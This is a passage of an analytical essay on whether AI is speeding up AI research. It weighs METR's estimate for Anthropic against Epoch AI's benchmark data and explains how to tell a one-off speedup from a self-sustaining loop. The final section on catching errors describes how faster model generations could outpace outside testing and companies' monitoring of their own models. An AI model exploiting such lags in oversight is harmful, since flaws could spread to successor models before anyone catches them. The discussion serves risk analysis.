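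Past data can't easily settle this question because AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. A company could find out by randomly giving its research teams different computing budgets and comparing their progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes this experiment, among others.

A shortage of data could also limit this feedback loop. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to learn mostly from material it generates itself, and to find methods that need far less data, since people manage with far less. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, replies that much of what an AI researcher needs to know is not written down anywhere, and that some of it depends on studies nobody has run yet. He thinks collecting this knowledge would lengthen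 a takeoff by several years. Self-generated data has worked best in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, so its success there is weak evidence against Reed's point about research judgement.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that a loop in which AI improves AI could produce faster-than-exponential growth. They expect friction to slow that growth eventually, producing an S-shaped curve as in other finite systems, but write that nobody knows at what point the slowdown will come.

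### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best public evidence on what is happening now is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

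METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year.

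That last finding bears most directly on r, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, saying that the information could help competitors. METR was free to say what depended on redacted material, and it also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is therefore an informed judgement by people with unusual access.

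Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculated how much help researchers must be getting for overall progress to double. Capability depends on training compute and software. If each used to contribute equally, software progress has to triple to double the total while compute progress stays the same, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

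Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally to software progress, so progress rises with the square root of labour. On that assumption, the researchers must be working as if they were four to nine times faster. Cotra raises this to about ten because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

Other estimates are lower. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that its best model let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that the value of their work had increased by 1.4 to 2 times. Kwa (2026), also of METR, argues that under standard economic models, the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic implies a more than twofold speedup, provided the code is as good and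 as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

These figures measure different things at different times, so they need not conflict. But if Cotra's calculation is roughly right, a tenfold increase in researchers' speed only doubled progress. Much of the gain would then be lost before it could feed the next improvement, which is a problem for the idea of a runaway.

### Why Epoch AI's data looked different

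According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Epoch AI fits a straight line that rises 14 points a year to the best scores on its index since September 2024. Models without explicit reasoning had improved by six points a year. The faster rate came with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. One was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, as a strong feedback loop would. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best on three of four measures. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the result does not rule out a loop. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it allowed models only five attempts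 and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not trained them for.

Looking at each company separately resolves much of the apparent conflict with METR. In Epoch AI's published scores, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. Extending the second period to late July, when a new Anthropic model failed to beat the June score, lowers that rate to about 19. Anthropic sped up while the industry's best score kept rising at roughly its old rate, because OpenAI had held the lead for most of that time.

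nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on an online forum, used this pattern to challenge METR's explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's doubled once too, a year later. If agents had caused a second acceleration, the leading edge of the industry should by now be moving at four times its original pace, and it isn't. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

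This is a serious alternative, and the public scores can't exclude it. METR had reasons it could not publish for crediting AI, as well as scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models do not. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also matched it well. That would leave a smaller speedup for AI to explain.

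### A single speedup or a loop that sustains itself

A single change of pace isn't enough to work out r, the ratio of each gain to the one before it. METR's central figures put progress at 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.72. A one-off gain of 0.72 with r = 0 would produce this figure. A first gain of 0.5 with r = 0.3 would come within 0.01 of it after many rounds, and a first gain of 0.34 with r = 1.1 would do so after two. The speedup would be over in the first two cases but only beginning in the third.

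What happens next would help to separate them, as long as the company's chips and staff keep growing at their usual rates:

- If AI gave researchers a fixed boost, progress should drift back toward its old rate, because the faster pace uses up easy ideas sooner.
- If progress holds steady at twice the old rate, AI's contribution is probably still growing, by just enough to offset the increasing difficulty.
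- If progress keeps speeding up, and each increase is at least as large as the last, the loop is sustaining itself.

The second pattern could also occur without any help from AI, because a new training method can open up easy improvements that keep progress fast for some time. Researchers would therefore also need a direct test. A company could give two similar teams the same starting code and computing budget, and let one use the company's newest model while the other used last year's. Repeating this with each generation would show whether each new model adds more to research than the one before. This would be the AI research equivalent of the two-round experiment that Luo and colleagues proposed for robots. They report that robots trained on data from their own practice often make modest gains that level off, and sometimes get worse.

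Anthropic argues that even a conservative reading of its evidence implies compounding acceleration, because each researcher now directs far more work than before. That shows a speedup, but even a large speedup is compatible with any value of r. METR's survey, by contrast, covers more than one date. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027. The expected rise of 0.5 is smaller than the earlier rise of 0.7, which looks more like leveling off than a runaway process, though a forecast by people using the tools is weak evidence for either.

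The newest evidence is mixed. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is shorter than the four months Anthropic cited earlier in the year and much shorter than the previous seven months. Some of the change could come from METR's new set of tasks. A day later, Naam reported that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could reliably complete had grown much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's tests predicted.

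Better scores raise r only if they reflect skills that research needs. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that companies train models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so progress on those tasks is weak evidence of progress on the rest of research. Salvaggio cites a study that gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and recognising when to start again. If those remain human tasks, people's judgement limits how much a better coding agent can add to its successor. However, the study tested particular agents at one time, so the weakness may not last.

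### Time to catch errors

Improvements can compound without causing harm. A loop that doubled the accuracy of the factory's photograph sorter every week would hurt nobody. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses compounding and harm separately. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July, but still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

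Compounding reduces the time available to find a fault before it matters. If outside testers need three months to find a serious flaw in a model, the developer makes three months' progress in the meantime. If the pace doubles, the developer makes what used to be six months' progress in that time, and the testers are studying a more outdated model. IFP warns that defences against AI-assisted attacks and companies' methods for monitoring their own models could fall behind in the same way.

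Researchers had plenty of time to find flaws in the networks AutoML produced. About five years after Zoph and Le published their controller, Pang and colleagues showed that many networks found by architecture search were easy to fool. The delay did little damage, partly because none of the flawed networks was designing the next ones. If each model helps to build its successor and a new one arrives every three months, a flaw that takes five years to find could pass through 20 generations first.
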